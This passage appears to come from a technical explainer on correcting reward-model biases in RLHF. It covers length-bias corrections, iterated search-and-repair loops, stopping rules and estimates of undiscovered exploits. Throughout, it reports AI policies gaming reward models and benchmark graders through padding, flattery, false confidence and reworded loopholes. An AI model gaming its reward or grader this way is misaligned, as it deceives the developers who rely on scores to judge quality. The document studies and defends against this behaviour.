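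A second theorem shows that a developer can identify the outcome by measuring true quality and every spurious feature in both policies' answers. This is true almost by definition, because the outcomes are defined by those same measurements. The theorem is useful as a list of what to measure, but getting a trustworthy measure of quality and a complete list of spurious features is still hard.

### Two published corrections, tested again

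Lamparth and colleagues retested two ways of correcting length bias. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) fits a smooth curve to the relation between length and score and subtracts it. The method of Fein and colleagues removes a length direction from the reward model's internal state. For each prompt, five reward models each chose the best of 64 answers written by a small Llama model.

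On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the curve reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts together, but increased it from 0.103 to 0.116 among answers to the same prompt. The within-prompt correlation is the relevant one for best-of-N selection, which only compares answers to the same prompt. The correlation across all prompts also reflects differences between prompts, such as some questions needing longer answers than others, and these don't affect which answer wins.

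The table gives the correlation within prompts, followed by how often the answer chosen after each correction beat the one chosen before it. The win rates are adjusted for length.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After the curve | After removing the direction | Win rate, curve | Win rate, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
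| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The curve turned three preferences for longer answers into preferences for shorter ones, and quality fell significantly for two of the five reward models. On school mathematics problems, it also cut the accuracy of the Allen Institute model's choices from 71.5% to 67.9%. Removing the direction worked better, improving the choices of four reward models. But it made the Allen Institute's model worse, even though it brought that model's length correlation almost to zero. Removing a correlation therefore doesn't guarantee better answers, even when the developer measures it within prompts.

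Most of these changes in win rate are small, and the adjusted win rate still varies somewhat with length. Lamparth and colleagues used one untuned setting for the curve, and several of them had helped develop the rival method. They also tracked only length, so the retest cannot distinguish overcorrection from substitution.

### Thirty published methods

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. None had measured both true quality and a stated set of other spurious features in optimized answers. In five works, quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of them comes from the retest above. Another twelve reported better policies but did not report the other features. The remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on a policy's quality.

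RRM, Crome and the length method of Shen and colleagues are among the 12, and PRISM and *Patterning in Practice* are among the 13. The survey does not show that any of these methods moved a bias, and a better policy is good evidence that a correction was worthwhile. But no work in the survey measured how confident the optimized answers were, and the penalty experiment suggests that confidence is one of the features most likely to change when developers correct for length.

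### What this means for biases without names

The argument applies most directly to methods that subtract one named feature. The exact proof does not cover retraining on a varied set of exploits, but the same comparison between two policies still works there, because the outcomes depend only on the answers the policies write, not on how the developer changed the reward.

A developer can learn whether a correction helped by reliably judging the quality of answers from both policies, without naming any other bias. In the penalty experiment, TriviaQA accuracy showed the harm without anyone measuring confidence. If the researchers had tested only length, MMLU and sycophancy, the penalty would have looked like a success.

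To find out where a bias went, researchers have to name the features they will measure. Lamparth and colleagues knew to measure confidence because earlier research had linked it to length and to reward. If the policy had started mentioning goblins instead, and quality had still risen, the correction would have looked like a plain success in their measurements. Correcting and tracking several features at once covers more possibilities, but still misses a bias that moves to a feature not on the list. Lamparth and colleagues recommend claiming only "no substitution within the measured panel."

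Averages can also hide a change in a listed feature. A policy that becomes more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones may have the same average confidence as before.

Reading the optimized answers can add biases to the list. OpenAI reports that no failed evaluation or jump in a training metric revealed the goblin habit. A single "little goblin" could be charming, and the pattern became obvious only across many answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) looked for exploits in the answers that policies wrote during training. After retraining the reward model on the first set of exploits, it found mostly different ones.

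The reading should be blind, so that readers do not just find what they expect. A developer could take 200 prompts, collect one answer from each policy, and shuffle each pair. Readers first say which answer is better, then sort a batch of answers into two piles by policy and write down how they told the policies apart. If they sort better than chance, something has changed. The developer then turns each description into a count or an edit and tests it on new answers, because some of the patterns readers notice will not be real.

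This method can miss rare habits and factual errors. A habit that appears in one answer in a thousand has only an 18% chance of appearing among 200 answers. According to research that Lamparth and colleagues cite, people are also less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers, so somebody has to check the facts separately.

### Checks to run

Most of the following checks come from the recommendations of Lamparth and colleagues. A developer should run them before claiming that a correction removed a bias:

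1. *Optimize against both rewards.* Use the original and corrected reward models with the same starting policy, prompts and settings. Best-of-N is a cheap first test, because both reward models can choose from the same answers. A short reinforcement learning run with several seeds is closer to real use. Repeat the comparison with a starting policy from a different model family.
2. *Compare quality.* Use a judge that played no part in the correction, and include open-ended questions with known answers. Multiple-choice questions missed the harm in the penalty experiment.
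3. *Measure other features in both sets of answers.* Include at least length, stated confidence and sycophancy. Add formatting, hedging, refusals and any biases that a search has found, and report the direction of each change.
4. *Measure reliance within prompts.* A correlation across all prompts can vanish while the one that affects selection grows.
5. *Check the scale.* Report the standard deviation of the scores on a fixed set of answers before and after the correction. If it changed, rescale the corrected scores to the old spread and optimize again.
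6. *Re-estimate the correction from other data.* If human labels and a language model's labels lead to different outcomes, the result depends on who did the labelling.
7. *Read optimized answers blind.* Add whatever the readers find to the list of measured features, and count it in new answers from both policies.
8. *If quality fell, try a weaker correction.* Subtract a quarter, a half and three quarters of the feature's contribution. If one of these beats the original reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried useful information, and the developer should look for a correction that separates its useful part from the bias.

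## Repeating the loop and deciding when to stop

In published experiments, repeating the search and the correction usually makes a reward model harder to exploit. But nobody appears to have continued until a new kind of search found nothing, and some loops only correct the latest exploit.

### Three kinds of convergence

*Same-search convergence* means that the search used in the loop no longer finds exploits. Adv-RM reached it after two rounds. *Fresh-search convergence* means that a different search with a larger budget also finds none. *Policy convergence* means that a policy optimized hard against the reward model raises its score only by giving better answers. Developers ultimately need policy convergence, but same-search convergence is much easier to test.

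An experiment on the board game Go shows how misleading the easy test can be. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studied KataGo, a program that is far stronger than any human player but loses to opponents who lure it into building a ring of stones and then capture the ring. For nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final version of KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against earlier attackers.

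In three rounds, the attacker did poorly against the defender it was training to beat, so the loop seemed close to same-search convergence. But the last attacker beat those three defenders too, which suggests that the earlier attackers had got stuck. The researchers also trained a new attacker that had never played the intermediate defenders. It won 81% of its games against the final defender, using less than 5% of the compute spent on that defender. It won by capturing yet another kind of ring, although it did worse when the defender looked at more moves before playing.

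Go ought to be easier to defend than open-ended text, because the rules limit the possible moves and the final score determines who won. People can also quickly learn to avoid the trap. The program seems to have learned to recognize particular rings rather than rings in general.

For learned reward models, published work shows same-search convergence but not the other two kinds. The closest test of fresh-search convergence used programs that grade AI agents. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), a weaker hacker that can read the grading code helps build the defences, and then a stronger hacker that cannot read the code attacks them. The paper reports experiments that support the claim that the defences resist the stronger hacker.

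There is partial evidence for policy convergence. When Tamber and colleagues trained policies against adversarially trained reward models, the policies drifted less from their starting point, and a language-model judge preferred their answers. Adversarial training reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Stronger adversarial training gave no significant further gain in the judge's preferences.

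### The loop as a game

The loop resembles a game in which a searcher looks for the exploit that raises the score most and a developer removes it. Suppose padding adds 3 points to an answer's score, a confident tone adds 2 and flattery adds 1, and the searcher always finds the largest bonus. The developer then retrains the reward model from scratch on the original preference data plus some correction pairs. Any bias without correction pairs comes back, because the model learns it again from the original data.

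| Round | Bonuses if only the latest pairs are kept (padding, confidence, flattery) | Search finds | Bonuses if all pairs are kept | Search finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 1 | Padding | 3, 2, 1 | Padding |
| 2 | 0, 2, 1 | Confidence | 0, 2, 1 | Confidence |
| 3 | 3, 0, 1 | Padding | 0, 0, 1 | Flattery |
| 4 | 0, 2, 1 | Confidence | 0, 0, 0 | Nothing |

A developer who keeps only the latest pairs will alternate forever between correcting padding and correcting confidence. The search never reaches flattery, and every version of the model has an exploit worth at least 2 points. Keeping all the pairs lets the developer finish after three corrections. Beigi and colleagues guard against the cycle by continuing to train their auditor on older exploits.

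Game theory has a general version of the second result. In the *double oracle* method, each side keeps a list of the moves it has tried. Each round, the method solves the game restricted to the listed moves, then adds to each list that side's best reply to the other's solution. If the number of possible moves is finite, the process must end, at the latest when every move is on a list.

A small reward model may not be able to learn every correction, however. Suppose each version can drop only one bias. In *fictitious play*, each side responds to the average of everything the other has done so far. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these averages approach an equilibrium in any finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. In this example, the developer ends up correcting padding in 60% of rounds and confidence in 40%. Averaging the versions' scores leaves a bonus of 3 ×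 0.4 = 1.2 points for padding, 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 for confidence and 1 for flattery. The largest bonus is smaller than in any single version, but the reward model is still exploitable.

Both results require a finite set of moves and an exact best response at each step. The number of possible answers of up to 500 tokens is finite, but far too large for a guarantee based on trying them all to be useful. Searches also find good exploits rather than the best one. Retraining is inexact too, and may leave part of an old bonus in place. A correction can also create a new exploit, for example by penalizing confidence so heavily that hedging raises the reward.

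Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, call a reward model stable if optimizing a policy against it, and then retraining it on that policy's answers, gives the same reward model back. An existing theorem guarantees steady progress towards such a model, but one of its conditions is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition. For example, if padding adds 2.1 points and confidence adds 2.0, lowering the padding bonus by 0.2 can switch a policy from padding its answers to sounding confident. The loop may still converge without the guarantee, but only experiments can show whether it does.

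*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a more favourable theoretical result for a restricted setting. It studies reward models that score each step of a solution, and shows that a game between such a model and a generator converges with a particular training algorithm and added regularization. The paper leaves open whether training would be stable at large scale.

### Twenty rounds with people as the searchers

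Most correction loops run for only two or three rounds, and an older experiment suggests that this may be too few to judge them. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds in which paid workers tried to fool RoBERTa, a language model that had to decide whether a statement followed from a paragraph. The researchers used only ten paragraphs so that the model could improve quickly.

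In each round, workers wrote 550 statements and earned a bonus for each one that fooled the model, if other workers agreed on the correct label. The researchers then continued training the model on all the data collected so far. For comparison, one group wrote statements against a model that never changed, and another wrote them without seeing any model.

Over the first four rounds, the statements written without a model produced the most accurate classifier, so a developer who compared the methods after three rounds would have chosen that one. By round 20, however, the full loop's classifier made 26% fewer errors than that method's on a test set that specialists had written without trying to fool a model.

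Workers found it harder to fool the model as the rounds went on, but the model did not become reliable. Even after training on about 700 statements per paragraph, it reached only 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. The researchers stopped because validation accuracy had begun to level off. On two outside test sets, the model did about as well as it had before the loop, so what it learned about these ten paragraphs did not carry over. The adversarial statements also cost about twice as much to collect.

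RoBERTa is a small classifier by current standards, so these figures are weak evidence of how accurate a modern reward model would become. The experiment does show that many errors can remain even as the searcher's success rate falls.

### Four rounds with a gold reward model

Wolf and colleagues ran the most direct test on reward models, in a simulation with a gold reward model of seven billion parameters and a policy of 410 million. In each round, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new proxy and optimized the policy against it. The researchers ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for most settings, and compared three ways of handling data from earlier rounds:

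| Data used in round four | Preference pairs | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 | Much better than round one |
| Equal samples from every round | 1,000 | Slightly better than the latest round only |
| Everything from every round | 4,000 | Best |

In round one, the gold reward fell below zero when the policy drifted far enough from its starting point, but in round four it stayed positive at similar distances with all three methods.

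The loop that kept only the latest data did not return to its original failure, unlike the developer in the game. One likely reason is that its new pairs were ordinary answers from the current policy, and these answers varied in many features at once. A correction set built around a single exploit covers far fewer features, so a loop that trains on one is more likely to cycle back to the original failure.

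The table also shows that more rounds help both by supplying fresh answers from the current policy and by adding data. The latest-only method used 1,000 pairs in every round and still improved greatly, so fresh answers help even when the dataset doesn't grow. Mixing in older pairs without increasing the total added little. The full dataset was best, at least partly because it was four times as large.

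Wolf and colleagues also tried averaging the scores of the reward models from all rounds, somewhat as in fictitious play. With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging did no better than using the latest reward model alone. With 160-million-parameter proxies, it did nearly as well as keeping all the data.

The policy needs to be reinitialized each round. When the researchers continued training the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in round two, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four.

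Even with the best method, the policy did not converge. Gains shrank after round three, and some overoptimization remained after round four. In every round, the proxy's scores diverged from the gold scores again once the policy had drifted beyond the answers in the training data. Real loops also rely on a judge that can make mistakes. This simulation removed that problem by using the gold model both to label every pair and to measure the result.

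### Updating the reward throughout training

Two experiments from 2026 repeat the loop many times within a single training run. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* describes Dynalize, a method that subtracts penalties from the reward model's score without changing the model itself. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's answers, looks for an undesirable behavior that the reward model seems to encourage, and writes a penalty for it. A smaller model checks each new answer against the current list of penalties, and each one that applies lowers the score by half a point.

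In a counselling task, Dynalize found 20 habits in 200 steps. Some rare ones disappeared within a few steps, but the most common ones only became less frequent, so the list tended to grow. Without penalties, about 60% of replies eventually began with "Okay", and in a story-writing task nearly every story contained the word "galactic".

| Score on an outside benchmark | Best point in training | End of training | Fall |
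|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 0.32 |
| Counselling, with Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.12 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 4.1 |
| Stories, with Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 1.6 |

The penalties raised quality and removed more than half of the later decline. Part of the remaining decline may be chance, because noise tends to inflate the best point in a series. Dynalize also deletes a penalty when none of the sampled answers triggers it. This keeps the list short, but it allows an old bias to return until the search finds it again.

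Updating the reward model can fail even when the updates are very frequent. *CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained a video generator and updated its reward model up to ten times for every update to the generator. In a version where the generator aimed for a fixed target score, the amount of motion in its videos rose from 68 to 90 on a standard scale by step 300, then collapsed to 19 by step 750. The final version used the score of a real video for the same prompt as the target, and added a term that kept the generator's internal features close to those of real videos. Its motion score was 87 at step 600, and its average quality was the highest in the comparison.

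These numbers may not transfer to language models, but the same danger exists there. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other may settle on a better-hidden form of reward hacking. The survey also treats human preference data as a necessary outside reference. A developer can provide such a reference by including a fixed set of independently checked answers in every round.

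### Do the exploits run out?

The hopeful view is that a reward model has a limited number of serious faults and that searches find the worst ones early. Loops that repair grading programs fit this view well. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built a tool that looks for ways to get full marks on AI agent benchmarks without doing the tasks. They alternated attacks and repairs on four benchmarks that had no fatal design flaws. The share of tasks the tool could cheat on fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and within three rounds two had no exploitable tasks left.

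In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) repaired written rubrics for medical questions and found that exploits then gained a smaller scoring advantage. One language model wrote a useless answer designed to satisfy the rubric, and also an honest answer without seeing the rubric. The useless answer outscored the honest one by an average of 0.43 points before the repairs and 0.01 after them. Selection explains part of this fall, because the loop adopted a repair only if a new attack had a smaller lead than before. But policies trained with the full method also scored higher on an outside medical benchmark, at 0.533 against 0.506 without the adversary.

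The same experiment supports the sceptical view. After the first repair during training, the useless answers had lost most of their advantage, but the adversary still found another exploit in 247 of 293 cases, almost as often as before.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, continued for much longer. They trained a language model to earn points under five simulated sets of rules, such as those for airline tickets and credit cards. Whenever the model found a loophole, they added a rule against it and kept all the earlier rules. After 100 rounds, the model had found between 12 and 65 loopholes in each set, and the totals were still growing. Many later strategies were old tricks reworded to comply with the new rules, which had blocked the visible form of an exploit but not its underlying mechanism.

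Even so, most systems reached their highest score in the first half of the run, and later strategies often earned less. So the hopeful and sceptical views may both be right, if the large exploits disappear early and a long series of small ones remains.

Small exploits can still add up to a large one. If 20 habits each add 0.1 points and a policy can combine them, they add 2 points in total, as much as the confident tone in the game. In the counselling task, replies from a policy trained without penalties showed more than four of the listed habits on average. A developer should therefore measure how much a policy gains from all the remaining exploits together, as well as from the largest one.

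None of these three loops repaired a learned reward model. The benchmark results probably overstate how well the loop would work on one, because a programmer can completely close a particular loophole in a grading program, while retraining corrects a reward model only approximately. The results from simulated rules may understate it, because a reward model can generalize from examples in a way that a list of written rules cannot.

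### Rules for stopping

Many loops stop when they have used up a budget. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) sets a maximum number of rounds and may stop earlier if the hacker fails within its attack budget. The search in *ARES* (2026), which looks for failures in a policy and its reward model, ends after a target number of successes or a maximum number of attempts. Such limits control costs but don't measure how many exploits remain. Four further tests give better evidence:

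- *Use a fresh searcher.* It should have a different method, a larger budget and no part in the earlier rounds. If the loop used Adv-RM, the final test could use a search in words or a team of people. Once the developer trains on its finds, it is no longer fresh, and the next test needs another searcher.
- *Track the yield per round.* Count the distinct exploits that a judge confirms, record how many points each adds, and keep the search budget constant. Require a low yield in several consecutive rounds with different starting points, because a single search can get stuck, as some of the Go attackers did.
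- *Test for forgetting.* Keep some exploits from each round out of training and rerun them after every correction. In the game, this would have revealed the return of padding in round three.
- *Train a policy for longer than planned.* Compare its score with an independent judge's verdict on quality, and check whether bias substitution has moved the problem to another feature.

If a fresh search finds nothing in 300 independent attempts, the developer can conclude only that the searcher's true success rate is probably below 1%, because the upper end of the 95% interval is about 3 divided by the number of attempts. This limit applies only to that searcher and that kind of prompt.

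The developer should choose the stopping thresholds before the first round, such as a success rate below 1% and no remaining exploit worth more than 0.2 points, because otherwise it is tempting to stop after any good result. If another round would only reduce ordinary accuracy without changing the yield, it makes sense to stop the loop, but not to say that it has converged. The reward model may still be usable if policy training ends early and people keep reading the answers.

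### Estimating how many biases remain

Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many biases neither has found. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch, mark and release some animals, then catch a second group and count how many are marked.

Suppose one search finds 17 biases in a reward model, another finds 12 in the same model, and 6 appear on both lists. The first search found half of the biases on the second list. If it also found half of all the biases, the total is

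$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{17 \times 12}{6} = 34$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of biases that the two searches found, and $m$ is the number that both found. Together they found 17 + 12 − 6 = 23 biases, so about 11 remain. The uncertainty is large because these numbers are small. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval for the total that extends up to about 45.

The estimate assumes that a bias found by one search is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. This is rarely true. Padding is easy for almost any search to find, while triple spaces on political questions are hard. The overlap then consists mostly of easy biases and makes both searches look more thorough than they are. The same counts could come from a reward model with 172 biases:

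| Kind of bias | Total | First search finds | Second search finds | Both find, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 12 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Hard to find | 160 | 8 | 4 | 0.2 |
| All | 172 | 17 | 12 | 6.2 |

The formula gives about 33 here, less than a fifth of the true number. In general, if $p$ and $q$ are the two searches' chances of finding a particular bias, the estimate is roughly

$$N \times \frac{\text{average } p \times \text{average } q}{\text{average of } pq}$$

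When the same biases are easy for both searches to find, the denominator is larger than the numerator and the estimate is too low. This is especially likely when the searches use similar language models to propose candidates. A bias that neither search could find doesn't affect the estimate.

The estimate can also be too high. Adv-RM tends to find broken text, while a search in words finds features that someone can describe, so their lists might barely overlap even if each search had found nearly everything of its own kind. Matching the two lists also takes judgment. If a reader decides that two of the six shared biases are different, the overlap falls to 4 and the estimate rises from 34 to 51.

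A developer can reduce these problems by running both searches on the same prompts and, if they find enough biases, making separate estimates for those that are easy to find and those that are hard to find. When the two searches work in similar ways, the estimate is best treated as a rough minimum. A high estimate is therefore a good reason to run another round, but a low one is not enough reason to stop.
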